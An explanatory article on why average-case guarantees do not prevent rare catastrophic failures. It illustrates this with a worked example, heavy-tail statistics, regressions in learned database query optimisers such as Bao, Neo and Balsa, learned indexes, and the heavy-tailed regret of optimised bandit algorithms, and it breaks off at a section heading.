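# Rare catastrophic failures in deployed software, logistics and finance, and why average-case guarantees do not prevent them

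## What are an average-case guarantee and a tail catastrophe?

An average-case guarantee is a promise about a system's performance averaged over a stated range of inputs or runs, with no limit on how bad any single outcome can be. A tail catastrophe is a rare outcome so much worse than normal that it outweighs the gains elsewhere. A system can meet an average-case guarantee and still suffer a tail catastrophe. This matters for software that makes many decisions with little supervision, such as databases that tune themselves, programs that order stock for a supply chain, the networks behind airlines and cloud services, and automated trading and pricing. Such software can outperform the system it replaced on most days and still do most of its harm in a few extreme events.

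Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that developers typically judge machine-learning models by average performance, even in safety-critical fields. The paper considers a model with low mean error unsafe if its worst losses are very large.

### Basic terms and a worked example

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, such as seconds of delay, dollars lost or missed deliveries. A distribution gives the possible losses and the probability of each. The mean, or expected loss, is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, which here always means the worst losses.

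Suppose a company runs many similar computing jobs and can choose between two systems. System A takes 10 seconds on every job. System B takes 6 seconds on 999 jobs in 1,000 and 1,000 seconds on the other one. If the loss is running time, the mean for B is 0.999 × 6 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 7.0 seconds. B is therefore 30% faster on average, and once in 1,000 jobs it is 100 times slower. Engineers call the slow job a regression, a case in which the new system does worse than the one it replaced. (The word has an unrelated meaning in statistics, which plays no part here.)

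Many operators watch a percentile as well as the mean. The 99th percentile, or p99, is the value that 99% of outcomes do not exceed. B's p99 is 6 seconds, which looks better than A's 10, and it would still be 6 seconds if the slow job took a week.

An event with a one in 1,000 chance per job is likely to occur somewhere among a company's many jobs. If the jobs are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all finish in 6 seconds is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one slow job is about 63%. Over 5,000 jobs, that chance passes 99%. If slow jobs instead share a cause, such as a change in the data, they arrive in clusters. The mean stays the same, but quiet periods last longer and bad periods are worse.

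Whether the slow job is a catastrophe depends on what the company loses when it happens. With exactly one slow job in 1,000, A needs 10,000 seconds for the batch and B needs 6,994, so B saves about 50 minutes of machine time. A company that pays only for machine time should take B. But if a payment service stops working whenever a job runs for more than a minute, saving four seconds on each of the other 999 jobs hardly makes up for the outage, and average running time is the wrong measure of the company's loss.

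### Low expected loss on a fixed distribution

Most machine learning aims at low expected loss on inputs from one distribution. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, set out the standard form of the promise. A program learns a decision rule from a random sample of training data, and the guarantee is that

P{ expected loss of the learned rule ≤ expected loss of the best available rule + ε } ≥ 1 − δ.

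Here ε is a small tolerance and δ is the permitted chance of failure, which depends on the draw of the training data and any randomness in the learning program. If δ is 0.01 and someone repeated the whole process of collecting data and training 100 times, about 99 or more of the resulting rules would have a mean loss close to the best possible. This does not mean that 99% of cases will go well, and it guarantees nothing about any single case. Holland and Tanabe list several things that a small average loss does not guarantee, including performance on under-represented groups and resilience to rare catastrophes.

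The guarantee also holds only for the distribution from which the training data was drawn. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) describes average-case analysis as the search for good average performance under a specific probability distribution, and warns that it can encourage designers to over-fit an algorithm to that distribution. If the distribution of inputs changes after deployment, the guarantee no longer covers even average performance.

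Theorists have good reason to settle for average-case guarantees, because in some problems a worst-case guarantee is impossible. Holland and Tanabe give the example of guessing the centre of a bell curve from observations drawn from it. An observation could lie arbitrarily far from any guess, so the worst-case squared error is always infinite.

### Low expected regret over many decisions

Other systems learn while they work. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks among options, sees only the result of each pick, and balances trying options against using the best one so far. The usual measure of its success is regret, the gap between the results of its choices and those of the best available choices. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (Kristiadi, 2025) analyses a very simple version that tries every option a set number of times and then sticks with the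 one that did best in those trials. Its expected regret over T decisions grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, which is slower than T, so the expected regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

Some algorithms do better than this. *SkinnerDB* (Trummer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a database that learns the order in which to combine tables while a query is running. Its learning method's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices it makes, if every reward is between 0 and 1.

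That proviso means that no single choice can add more than one unit of regret. The theorem limits how many units pile up, but the size of a unit is the gap between the best and worst outcome, whatever that is. SkinnerDB keeps the unit small by cutting the work into very short time slices, so a bad choice wastes a slice and not the whole run, but an algorithm whose choices are irrevocable can't limit its losses this way.

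A guarantee on expected regret leaves two further gaps. First, regret is itself random, as Kristiadi points out, and the guarantee covers only its expected value. An expected regret of 10 could mean a regret of 10 in every run, or zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. Second, Kristiadi measures expected regret against the option with the best mean. Between System A and System B, that option is B, so an algorithm that always picks B has an expected regret of zero, even though some of its jobs take 1,000 seconds.

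A different definition of regret can reverse the ranking. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2021) defines regret for each database query separately, as the squared difference in performance between the chosen plan and the best plan for that query. On that measure, a slow job under System B scores 990 squared, or 980,100, which averages about 980 per job across all jobs. Always choosing A scores 4 squared on nearly every job, for an average of about 16. A therefore has much lower regret on the squared measure, although this measure is also an average.

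### A better mean than the baseline

In practice, the most important guarantee is often that the new system is better on average than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) contains a formal version for systems that learn from past records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected performance is no more than a small margin below the baseline's. The everyday version is the A/B test, in which a company gives a random half of its users the new product and compares the two groups' averages. System B would easily pass both the formal check and the A/B test.

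Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that comparing averages reveals little about individuals. Suppose half of users click under the old version and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who used to ignore the page and lost every user who used to click, leaving half the population worse off. The data fit both possibilities and everything in between, because nobody sees the same user under both versions at once. Kallus proves that such data cannot determine the share of people harmed except in degenerate cases, however large the experiment, although information about the users can narrow the range. Splitting the users into subgroups does not remove the problem, because a subgroup result is still a comparison of two means (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026).

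Regressions are easier to see in software because an engineer can often run the same job on both systems and compare the results, though only for jobs that somebody thought to run. Marcus and colleagues found the best plan for each query in their tests this way.

### What a mean does limit

When losses cannot be negative, a low mean limits how often large losses occur, but not how large they can get, as long as they become rarer in proportion. By Markov's inequality, which Kristiadi also sets out, the chance of a loss of at least *a* is no more than the mean divided by *a*. For System B, this means the chance of a job lasting 1,000 seconds or more is at most 0.7%. The actual chance is 0.1%.

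Suppose the company requires only that B's mean be no worse than A's 10 seconds. If one job in 1,000 is slow, that job can last 4,006 seconds, a little over an hour. If one job in a million is slow, it can last about four million seconds, or 46 days, and the two means would still be equal.

Experiments with simulated robots have produced the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested programs that had learned by trial and error to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a safety budget of 25 cost points per attempt. One of the five learning algorithms met the budget on its main task with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of attempts averaged 139. (The average over a stated worst share of cases is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.) This result needs some caution because the other eight combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the budget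 even on average. In the experiments behind *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail, and most combinations of method and task did not show this gap.

### The origin of the phrase

The phrase "tail catastrophe" comes from Marcus and colleagues' work on query optimisers. A query optimiser is the part of a database that chooses how to execute a request for data, and a learned optimiser makes or corrects that choice with a trained model. Before presenting their own system, Bao, the researchers list five obstacles that had kept learned optimisers out of practical use: long training times, failure to adjust when the data or the workload changes, tail catastrophe, decisions that nobody can inspect, and the difficulty of fitting the optimiser into a real database.

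Under "tail catastrophe", they report that learned optimisers could beat traditional ones on average but often did very badly in the tail, with some queries running 100 times slower, especially where training data was sparse. They acknowledge that some methods have statistical guarantees of being better in the average case, but say that such failures, "even if rare, are unacceptable in many real world applications."

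They cite SkinnerDB's guarantees from an earlier, shorter description published in 2018, and their dismissal is a little harsh. Most of the theorems in the 2019 paper do concern expected running time, compared with that of the best possible order of combining the tables. But one variant, which divides its time between learned plans and the traditional optimiser's plan, also has a worst-case bound. Trummer and colleagues prove that it never takes more than five times as long as the traditional plan alone. With such a bound, the slow job in the example could last at most 50 seconds. The objection is sound against a guarantee that covers only the mean, but a learning system can have other guarantees too.

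### Thin tails and heavy tails

A good mean is less reassuring when the tail of the distribution thins out slowly. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman describes 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. Both totals are surprisingly large. The likely explanation for the heights is that many of the students are a little over six feet tall, a pattern Wierman calls the conspiracy principle because many moderate values combine. The likely explanation for the followers is that one student is a celebrity with about a million of them, which he calls the catastrophe principle.

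Heights have a thin tail, so an extreme total is more likely to come from two moderately large values than from one huge one. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, shows this with the bell curve. The chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, so the chance of doing so twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of landing more than six standard deviations above the mean once is about one in a billion. The two moderate deviations are thus more than 1,800 times as likely as the single large one. The opposite is true of wealth. If two people picked at random own $36 million between them, the likeliest split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each.

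Formally, a loss X has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential. That is, for every positive *s*, e^(*sx*) · P(X > *x*) grows without limit as *x* grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where P(X > *x*) shrinks as a fixed power of *x*. If that power is 1.5, a loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, and this ratio is the same at every scale. For an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, a loss of ten times the mean is already about 8,000 times as rare as a loss equal to the mean, and a loss of 100 times the mean in practice never happens.

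When losses are heavy-tailed, a very large total usually comes from one extreme loss. This is almost always true for a large class of heavy-tailed distributions, including the Pareto, but the class does not include all of them. Some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite mean, so there is no finite expected loss to guarantee.

System B is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because none of its jobs lasts longer than 1,000 seconds. It falls behind A over a batch of 1,000 jobs only if the batch contains at least five slow jobs (a conspiracy), which happens in about four batches out of every 1,000. If the lengths of slow jobs had a heavy tail, a single job of more than 4,006 seconds would be enough to put B behind.

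## How can a self-tuning database be faster on average and far slower on some queries?

A database query specifies the result a person wants, such as every company that produced a horror film after 2010, but not how to find it. The query optimiser turns the query into an execution plan, a tree of steps that sets how to read each table, the order in which to combine (join) the tables, and which algorithm to use for each join. Every valid plan returns the same answer, but some plans take hundreds of times as long as others.

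A self-tuning database learns from past queries how to run new ones. It can be faster on average and far slower on some queries because a few of the available plans for running a query are extremely slow, and a model that predicts most run times well can still predict that one of these plans will be fast.

### Plans and row counts

A query that joins n tables can have on the order of n! possible plans in the worst case (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2024, *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*). For 12 tables, n! is about 479 million, and at that size PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, stops searching exhaustively. An optimiser can't run every candidate to find the fastest, so it uses a formula to estimate how much work each one will take. The most important input is the number of rows that each step will produce.

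Suppose a query filters table A and then finds the matching rows in table B. A loop join looks up each remaining row of A in an index on B, which takes four disk reads per row. A hash join loads all of B into memory, which takes 10,000 reads, and then finds every match without reading B again.

| Rows left in A | Reads of B with a loop join | Reads of B with a hash join |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10,000 |
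| 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 10,000 |

If the optimiser estimates 10 rows, it rightly chooses the loop join. If A actually has 1,000,000 matching rows, the database makes 4,000,000 reads, 400 times as many as the hash join needed. In the opposite error, a hash join for 10 rows makes 250 times as many reads as necessary, but it never makes more than 10,000. The loop join has no fixed limit, so in this example an underestimate is much more dangerous than an overestimate.

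Underestimates are common because optimisers usually assume that conditions are independent. Suppose that 1% of a million films are romances and 1% have the keyword "love". An optimiser that assumes independence estimates that 100 films meet both conditions. If every film with the keyword is a romance, the true number is 10,000. A third 1% condition lowers the estimate to one film, though the true number could still be 10,000. *Neo* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case. PostgreSQL always estimated that a certain join would produce about one row, so it favoured loop joins. The actual counts varied widely, and a plan with hash joins ran 60% faster.

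Other database systems make such errors too. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025), a review of industrial practice by a Microsoft researcher, cites a study by Leis and colleagues in which every database system routinely made large errors in row counts. These errors mattered much more than inaccuracies in the rest of the cost formula. Some commercial products now correct the choice while the query is running. SQL Server and Oracle, for instance, can switch from a hash join to a loop join once they have counted the actual rows. In the example above, the database would count the rows left in A and use the index only if there were fewer than 2,500.

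### One setting, opposite effects

Most research on learned optimisers uses the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries on a film database. In an example from Marcus and colleagues, PostgreSQL underestimates the row counts in query 16b and wrongly chooses a loop join, so turning off loop joins makes the query about three times faster. But the same setting makes query 24b almost 50 times slower.

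They call the second result "an arguably catastrophic regression". The "arguably" is fair, because a ratio does not show how much time is lost. On a different machine, Lehmann and colleagues measured query 24b at 28 milliseconds. If it ran fifty times slower, it would take about 1.4 seconds, which nobody would notice in a nightly report but which could be a serious problem for a web page that runs the query on every visit.

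No single setting speeds up some queries without slowing others. Marcus and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a workload of 5,000 queries. The best combination, which turned off loop joins for every query, was still significantly slower than PostgreSQL's own choices. Any improvement has to come from choosing differently for different queries, which is what a learned optimiser is meant to do.

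### Replacing the whole optimiser: Neo and Balsa

Neo, which Marcus, Negi and colleagues presented in 2019, replaces almost every part of a traditional optimiser with machine learning. It first trains a neural network on plans that PostgreSQL produced. The network takes a partly built plan and predicts how long the finished query will run. A search then builds a plan piece by piece, following the lowest predictions, for up to 250 milliseconds. The database runs the plan, and Neo adds the actual run time to its training data. After 100 rounds of training, Neo's plans for benchmark queries outside the training set took about 60% as long on average as PostgreSQL's.

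Neo saved nearly 500 seconds across the benchmark and sped up some queries by as much as 40 seconds, but it slowed query 24a by 8.5 seconds. Marcus and colleagues then changed the training objective from total run time to the relative improvement on each query, which penalises any slowdown against PostgreSQL. Under the new objective, only one query slowed down, by 43 milliseconds, but the total saving fell to 289 seconds. A large part of the average gain had therefore depended on accepting slowdowns on some queries.

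*Balsa* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) goes further and learns without any plans from an existing optimiser. This is hard because most plans for a query are slow, and some are disastrous. When six untrained versions of the system planned 94 benchmark queries, the median version's plans took 45 times as long as PostgreSQL's, and the worst version's took 79 times as long, or 2.5 hours against two minutes. Trial and error works less well here than in games such as chess, because a bad query plan makes the program wait longer before it can try again, while a bad move usually ends the game sooner.

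Balsa handles this in three ways. It first trains on a simple simulator that scores a plan by adding up its estimated row counts, so it can learn to avoid the worst plans without running them. When it runs real queries, it stops any plan that exceeds a time limit derived from earlier runs. When it explores, it picks the best-rated plan it has not yet tried, since a random plan would probably be terrible. On unseen benchmark queries, Balsa's plans ran 1.7 times faster in total than PostgreSQL's. Some queries ran slower, but most of them were already fast, so they hardly affected the total.

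Yang and colleagues also built their own version of Neo for comparison. Its run times jumped unpredictably even after hours of training. On unseen queries, the median total run time varied between one and five times PostgreSQL's, and the worst reached ten times. A competitor's reimplementation is not ideal evidence, but Lehmann and colleagues report that Neo's developers checked this version and considered it suitable for benchmarking.

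### Where the regressions come from

An optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted run time, so it tends to pick plans whose run time the model underestimates. Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?*, compared seven learned models with PostgreSQL's cost formula. On a film database new to the models, all seven had a lower median prediction error than the formula. But when the researchers used the models to choose join orders for a set of benchmark queries, none beat PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL's plans took 510 seconds in total, while the worst learned model's plans took 832.

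The models had large errors in the tail, which a median does not show. Suppose a model badly underestimates the run time of one plan in 100, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one such plan among 48 candidates is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%. Among 1,000 candidates, at least one is nearly certain. Since the error makes a slow plan look fast, the search may well select it. Searching more plans therefore raises the risk of choosing a plan like this, as well as the chance of finding a good one.

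Training data has the fewest examples where these errors do the most harm. Heinrich and colleagues point out that the models are usually trained on queries that a traditional optimiser has already planned, so the data contains few bad plans. Time limits make the bias worse. If loop joins on large tables run past the limit and are dropped from the data, only the loop joins that worked well remain. A model trained on them will tend to rate loop joins as fast. Adding the traditional formula's estimate as an input helped considerably.

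Neo's developers had a related problem when they tried to train it without PostgreSQL's plans and stopped every query after five minutes. The limit capped the time spent on each bad plan, but it also gave a plan that would have taken seven minutes the same score as one that would have taken a week, so the network could not learn that the first was better. After three weeks of training, its plans were still not as good as those from the usual method.

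A model that worked well can make some queries slower after the data changes. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with Bao, the system that Marcus and colleagues built. They trained some models on the full film database and others on a copy with half the films, and compared them on the full database. Query 31c took 0.35 seconds with full training and 8.4 seconds with half, a factor of 24. Query 16b hit the time limit under one of the four half-trained models and ran 19 seconds slower under the other three. A few queries ran faster with half training, by a factor of 1.9 at most. The database's own statistics were up to date but didn't prevent the slowdowns, probably because the half-trained models had not been trained on row counts so large.

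Exploration adds a risk that better data cannot fully remove, because a live database tries uncertain options on users' actual queries. Marcus and colleagues warn that this may make regressions more erratic. The problem extends beyond databases. Fan and Glynn have proved that bandit algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret have heavy-tailed regret.

### How Bao chooses a plan

Bao keeps the existing optimiser and learns which of its features to turn off for each query. In the main experiments it worked as follows:

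1. The existing optimiser plans the query 48 times, once for each "hint set". A hint set allows some of the three join algorithms (hash, merge and loop) and some of the three ways of reading a table.
2. Bao turns each plan into a tree of numbers. Each node records the type of operation, the estimated row count and cost, and, as an option, how much of the table is already in memory.
3. A neural network predicts how long each plan will run. It uses tree convolution, which slides small tree-shaped filters over the plan to detect patterns, such as one hash join feeding another.
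4. Bao selects the plan with the lowest prediction, and the database runs it.
5. Bao stores the plan with its actual run time. After every 100 queries, it trains a new network on the 2,000 most recent runs.

This design rules out most of the plans that made Balsa's early training so slow, because a mature optimiser produces all 48 candidates. Catastrophes are still possible, and the fifty-fold slowdown of query 24b comes from a hint set of this kind. Row counts also remain a problem. The network receives the optimiser's estimates but no table names, so it makes the same prediction for two plans with the same operations and estimates, even if one will process 10 rows and the other a million. Lehmann and colleagues criticise the encoding on similar grounds. However, the encoding means that Bao does not have to start again from scratch when the structure of the database changes.

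Bao uses Thompson sampling to explore. It draws a set of network weights at random, with a higher chance of drawing weights that the data make more plausible, whereas ordinary training looks for the weights that best fit the data. Nearly every draw gives the same prediction for a plan that resembles many others in the data, but predictions for an unfamiliar plan vary from draw to draw, and eventually one is low enough that Bao tries the plan.

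Sampling a neural network's weights exactly is difficult, so Bao uses an approximation called the bootstrap. It picks *n* runs at random from the *n* it has stored, putting each one back before picking the next, and trains the network on those picks. Some runs appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a particular run is missing is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is about 37% for any large *n*.

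As a result, the method retains records of common events much more reliably than of rare ones. If a certain kind of disastrous plan appears only once in the stored runs, more than a third of newly trained networks will have no record of it, and each network stays in use for 100 queries. With three such runs, the chance that a network's training data omits all of them falls to about 5%. Bao also keeps only the latest 2,000 runs, so it eventually discards the record of any disaster that does not recur. Marcus and colleagues report no catastrophe of this kind, and the network may generalise from other slow plans.

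Administrators can protect important queries by marking them as critical. Bao then periodically runs each marked query with every hint set and stores the results. After each retraining, it checks whether the new network picks the fastest hint set for those queries. If not, Bao gives the failed cases more weight and retrains until the network chooses correctly. According to Marcus and colleagues, this ensures that Bao never selects a regressing plan for a marked query. However, it only ensures that the choice agrees with the latest trial, and a different plan may be best if a table has grown a hundredfold since then. It also relies on somebody marking the right queries in advance.

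An administrator can use Bao more cautiously by turning it off for a single query or running it in an advisory mode, in which it only recommends hint sets. In a later summary, Marcus and colleagues add that when regressions are never acceptable for a workload, Bao can explore offline, away from live queries.

### What squared regret rewards

Bao's stated goal is to minimise squared regret, which is the square of the difference in run time between the chosen plan and the plan from the best hint set for each query. One error of 100 seconds therefore counts as much as 10,000 errors of one second, whereas in total run time it would count as much as 100. Because regret is measured in seconds and not as a ratio, short queries can slow down many times over with little effect on it. If query 24b normally takes 28 milliseconds, slowing it down fifty-fold adds about 1.9 to the squared regret, while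 slowing a five-minute query by 20% adds 3,600. The objective protects long queries, which suits a company that pays for computing time, but it gives little protection to a short query on which a customer is waiting.

Squaring the regret affects which plan is chosen only when run times are uncertain. If Bao could predict them perfectly, the same plan would minimise both the regret and its square. When run times vary, squaring can favour the steadier plan even if the other has a lower mean, as it did with System A and System B.

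However, Bao's rule for selecting plans is less cautious than its stated objective. The rule picks the plan with the lowest predicted run time without calculating expected squared regret, and a single prediction doesn't show how much the run time might vary. If the network predicted means accurately, Bao would choose the plan with the lowest mean, however bad its worst case. Thompson sampling accounts for uncertainty, but uses it to decide which plans to explore, not which ones to avoid.

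### What Bao achieved

Marcus and colleagues tested Bao on three workloads: 5,000 queries on film data, 5,000 on ten years of posts from StackExchange's question-and-answer sites, and 2,000 from a company's internal dashboards. The queries, the data or the table structure changed during each test. Bao had not run any of the queries before planning them, and it learned only from the plans it chose. Compared with PostgreSQL, it cut both cost and total run time by almost half, with training included. The gain over a commercial database was about 20%.

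In all three workloads, about 20% of the queries accounted for 80% of the run time on PostgreSQL. On the film data, the median query took 280 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile was 21 seconds. Bao's gains came almost entirely from the slowest queries. On one type of cloud machine, the 99th percentile fell from 130 seconds to under 20 seconds, while the median improved by less than 5%. In these tests, the traditional optimiser produced the extreme slowdowns, and the learned one removed many of them.

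Some queries can get slower even when p99 falls, because p99 is calculated separately for each set of run times, without matching the queries. Marcus and colleagues therefore also checked individual queries for regressions. They trained Bao on the film workload without the 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark, froze the network, and ran each of the 113 with Bao's plan and with PostgreSQL's. Three regressed, each by less than three seconds, and ten became more than 20 seconds faster.

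This is good evidence against catastrophic slowdowns, and better than most papers on learned optimisers provide, but 113 queries is a small sample for detecting rare ones. If one query in 100 were disastrously slow, a random sample of that size would still contain none about a third of the time. The test also froze the network, so it covered only one trained model, not the long series of retrained models that a live system would use.

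Bao's other losses were small and frequent. Bao took up to 230 milliseconds to plan a query, compared with 140 for PostgreSQL, which matters if the query takes only 50 to run. On the fastest 20% of the film queries, Bao took 4.5 minutes in total and PostgreSQL took 4.2. When the whole database fitted in memory and four queries ran at once, the processors were fully loaded and the extra planning outweighed the gains.

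### Later tests of learned optimisers

Independent tests have been less favourable. Lehmann and colleagues compared Neo, Bao, Balsa and two other learned optimisers with PostgreSQL under the same conditions. The benchmark's 113 queries come from 33 templates, and variants of one template join the same tables with different filters. A system trained on one variant can do well on another by reusing what worked for the first. The researchers therefore chose the test queries in three ways: one variant of each template, queries picked at random, and whole templates left out of training.

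PostgreSQL generally did best. With one variant of each template held out, the test queries ran for about 30 seconds under both PostgreSQL and Bao, but Bao spent an extra 8.5 seconds on planning and was 25% slower overall. Neo took 93 seconds and Balsa 134. On one especially hard split with whole templates held out, three test queries hit the time limit under Neo, as did 15 queries across the training and test sets under Balsa. Because those queries were stopped at the limit, the totals may understate the losses. Another system, HybridQO, matched PostgreSQL on most splits and beat it on a few, but some of its queries also timed out.

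Neo and Balsa did two to three times better with random splits than with the supposedly easier split by variant. The results evidently depended heavily on which queries were in the test set, as one would expect when a few slow queries dominate the total. Lehmann and colleagues also found that the systems with the longest training times had the worst results. Bao trained for about two hours on this benchmark and Balsa for 40 to 85 hours. Because the systems differ in design, this comparison does not show that extra training made any one of them worse.

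Bao's developers had trained it on thousands of queries, but in this test it had only the benchmark's own training queries, which it saw repeatedly. The results therefore show how Bao performs with sparse data, when Marcus and colleagues had said tail catastrophes were especially likely.

Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *RELOAD*, counted regressions query by query. They tracked 26 benchmark queries, from templates absent from the training set, as training went on. They ran PostgreSQL's plan for each query ten times and treated differences within two standard deviations as noise. A "plateau" is a query on which the learned system stayed slower than PostgreSQL throughout, and a "rebound" is one on which it was faster at first and then got worse again.

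| System | Plateaus | Rebounds | Total out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| LOGER | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Balsa | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Balsa with RELOAD | 5 | 4 | 9 |

RELOAD is an addition to existing learned optimisers. It stores pieces of past plans and trains more often on those that are recent or whose run times the network predicted badly. With this addition, Balsa's total run time on the 26 queries was 36% lower than PostgreSQL's. Yet 9 of the 26 still counted as failures, which a company that looked only at the total would miss.

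These counts treat a query that ended up slightly outside the noise band the same as one that ran 100 times slower, so the table shows that regressions are common but not whether catastrophic ones are. The figure for Bao needs particular caution because Lee and colleagues ran it with five hint sets instead of 48. Marcus and colleagues had found that five carefully chosen sets still reduced total run time substantially, but having fewer sets leaves fewer ways to improve any given query.

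### Learned indexes and postponed work

A learned component can also be very slow on a few queries without having made a bad choice. A database uses an index to find a record by its key, such as a customer number. The traditional kind, a B+-tree, is a balanced tree in which every search takes a similar number of steps. A learned index uses a model of how the keys are distributed to predict where a record is, then searches near that position. This is very fast if the keys follow a simple pattern.

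Insertions and deletions move the records and make the predictions less accurate. Most designs handle this by leaving gaps or collecting changes in a buffer, and occasionally reorganising the data and retraining the model. *HIRE* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) observes that learned indexes often improve average performance by delaying expensive operations in this way. The operation that triggers the reorganisation has to wait for it. Like System B, such an index is fast on almost every operation and very slow on a few.

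Zhang and colleagues compared three learned indexes with a B+-tree on real datasets of 200 million keys. The learned indexes were generally faster at looking up single records. When most operations were lookups, one of them, ALEX, handled 2.5 times as many operations per second as the B+-tree on an easy dataset and 1.2 times as many on a hard one. But in a test that mixed insertions, deletions and searches for ranges of keys, the learned indexes' latencies rose much more steeply from the median to the 99.9th percentile than the B+-tree's did. Postponed work is probably not the whole reason, since most of the learned indexes were also slower on average at range searches.

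Their own design, HIRE, had tail latency up to 51% lower than the B+-tree and up to 98% lower than the learned indexes. It retrains in the background while other operations continue, and it uses ordinary B+-tree nodes wherever the keys do not fit a straight line. Its main drawback was that the initial build took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as for one of the other learned indexes.

### Use in production

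Database companies have been slow to put learned optimisers into production. Tian gives several reasons for this hesitancy: real products are far more complex than research prototypes, engineers need to be able to explain and debug a plan, training and prediction cost money, and a model trained on past queries may cause regressions when the workload changes. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (November 2026), a study of performance problems in open-source databases, also notes that regressions on some queries still hinder adoption.

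Learning is still used in narrower roles. Tian distinguishes a "heart transplant", which replaces the optimiser, from a "pacemaker", which adjusts it, and finds that the second is often more feasible. Microsoft's SQL Server compares estimated with actual row counts and corrects its assumptions when a query recurs. Google's BigQuery uses the history of earlier queries to choose joins and the number of parallel workers. Amazon's Redshift uses machine learning to decide which intermediate results to store, and Databricks uses it to maintain the statistics that row estimates depend on. QO-Advisor uses a modified form of Bao's method in production to recommend settings for SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for very large datasets. It includes a safeguard against regressions, as do the research system Eraser and Microsoft's PerfGuard.

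Traditional optimisers can also make some queries slower, for example after a software upgrade, and commercial databases commonly store earlier plans so they can go back to them. Tian argues that the aim of query optimisation has changed from always finding the best plan to mainly avoiding really bad ones.

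## Why does learning for the best expected result leave a heavy tail?

A database that learns on live queries has to decide how often to retry a plan that did badly. Retrying wastes time if the plan is slow, but giving up may leave a good plan unused. An algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret retries as rarely as it can, so it may ignore a good plan for a very long time after early bad luck. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) works out how heavy this makes the tail of the algorithm's regret.

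### The lowest possible expected regret

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit. In its simplest form, an algorithm chooses between two options in each of T rounds and receives a random reward from the one it chose. Option 1 has the higher mean reward and Option 2's mean is lower by a gap Δ, but the algorithm does not know this. Its regret is

R(T) = Δ × (number of rounds in which it chose Option 2).

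This definition compares only means, so an unlucky reward from Option 1 adds nothing to the regret. The regret of a run cannot exceed Δ × T.

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that expected regret must grow at least as fast as log T (the natural logarithm) for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem of a given kind. Theorists call such an algorithm consistent. Its expected number of wrong choices grows more slowly than any power of T, whichever option is better. Without this condition, an algorithm that always chose Option 1 would have no regret here, though it would do terribly wherever Option 2 was better. On average, a consistent algorithm must choose Option 2 at least about

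log T / d(μ₂, μ₁)

times, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means. The quantity d, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one reward from Option 2 reveals, on average, about whether its mean is μ₂ or μ₁. For rewards that follow a bell curve with variance σ², d is Δ²/(2σ²). With a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 1, d is 0.005, so a million rounds require about 2,760 trials of Option 2, for a regret of about 276.

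Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimised if it attains this minimum. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB are two examples. KL-UCB scores each option by adding a margin for uncertainty to its average reward so far, then picks the option with the higher score. For bell-curve rewards with a variance of 1, the margin in round *t* for an option with *n* trials is √(2 log *t* / *n*). The margin shrinks with each trial of the option and grows very slowly between trials, so the algorithm eventually tries a neglected option again.

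### A tail that falls as 1/x

For an optimised algorithm with bell-curve rewards, and for many other kinds of reward, Fan and Glynn prove that

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x.

This holds for values of x from any small fixed power of T up to a constant multiple of T. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms approaches 1 as T grows, so the formula gives the power of x but not the constants. A regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. The regret follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a very heavy tail, cut off at the largest regret possible in T rounds.

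The tail is nearly as heavy as it can be with such a low mean. By Markov's inequality, the chance that regret exceeds *c*T is at most a constant times log T / T, and the theorem shows that the actual chance is about 1/T. The same inequality was less accurate for System B, where it overstated the chance of a slow job sevenfold.

Even so, the disastrous runs hardly affect expected regret. In most long runs, the number of wrong choices is close to the Lai-Robbins minimum, which is also the expected number, so the disastrous runs' share of expected regret shrinks toward zero as T grows. In the million-round example, choosing Option 2 half the time would mean a regret of 50,000. If the chance of that were one in 50,000, it would add only about 1 to an expected regret of about 276.

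Higher moments reflect the disasters because they give large regrets more weight. For any power *p* above 1, the expected value of R(T)^*p* grows at least roughly as fast as T^(*p* − 1). The expected squared regret therefore grows at least roughly as fast as T, whereas the square of a typical run's regret grows only as (log T)², which is about 190 when T is a million.

### Bad luck at the start

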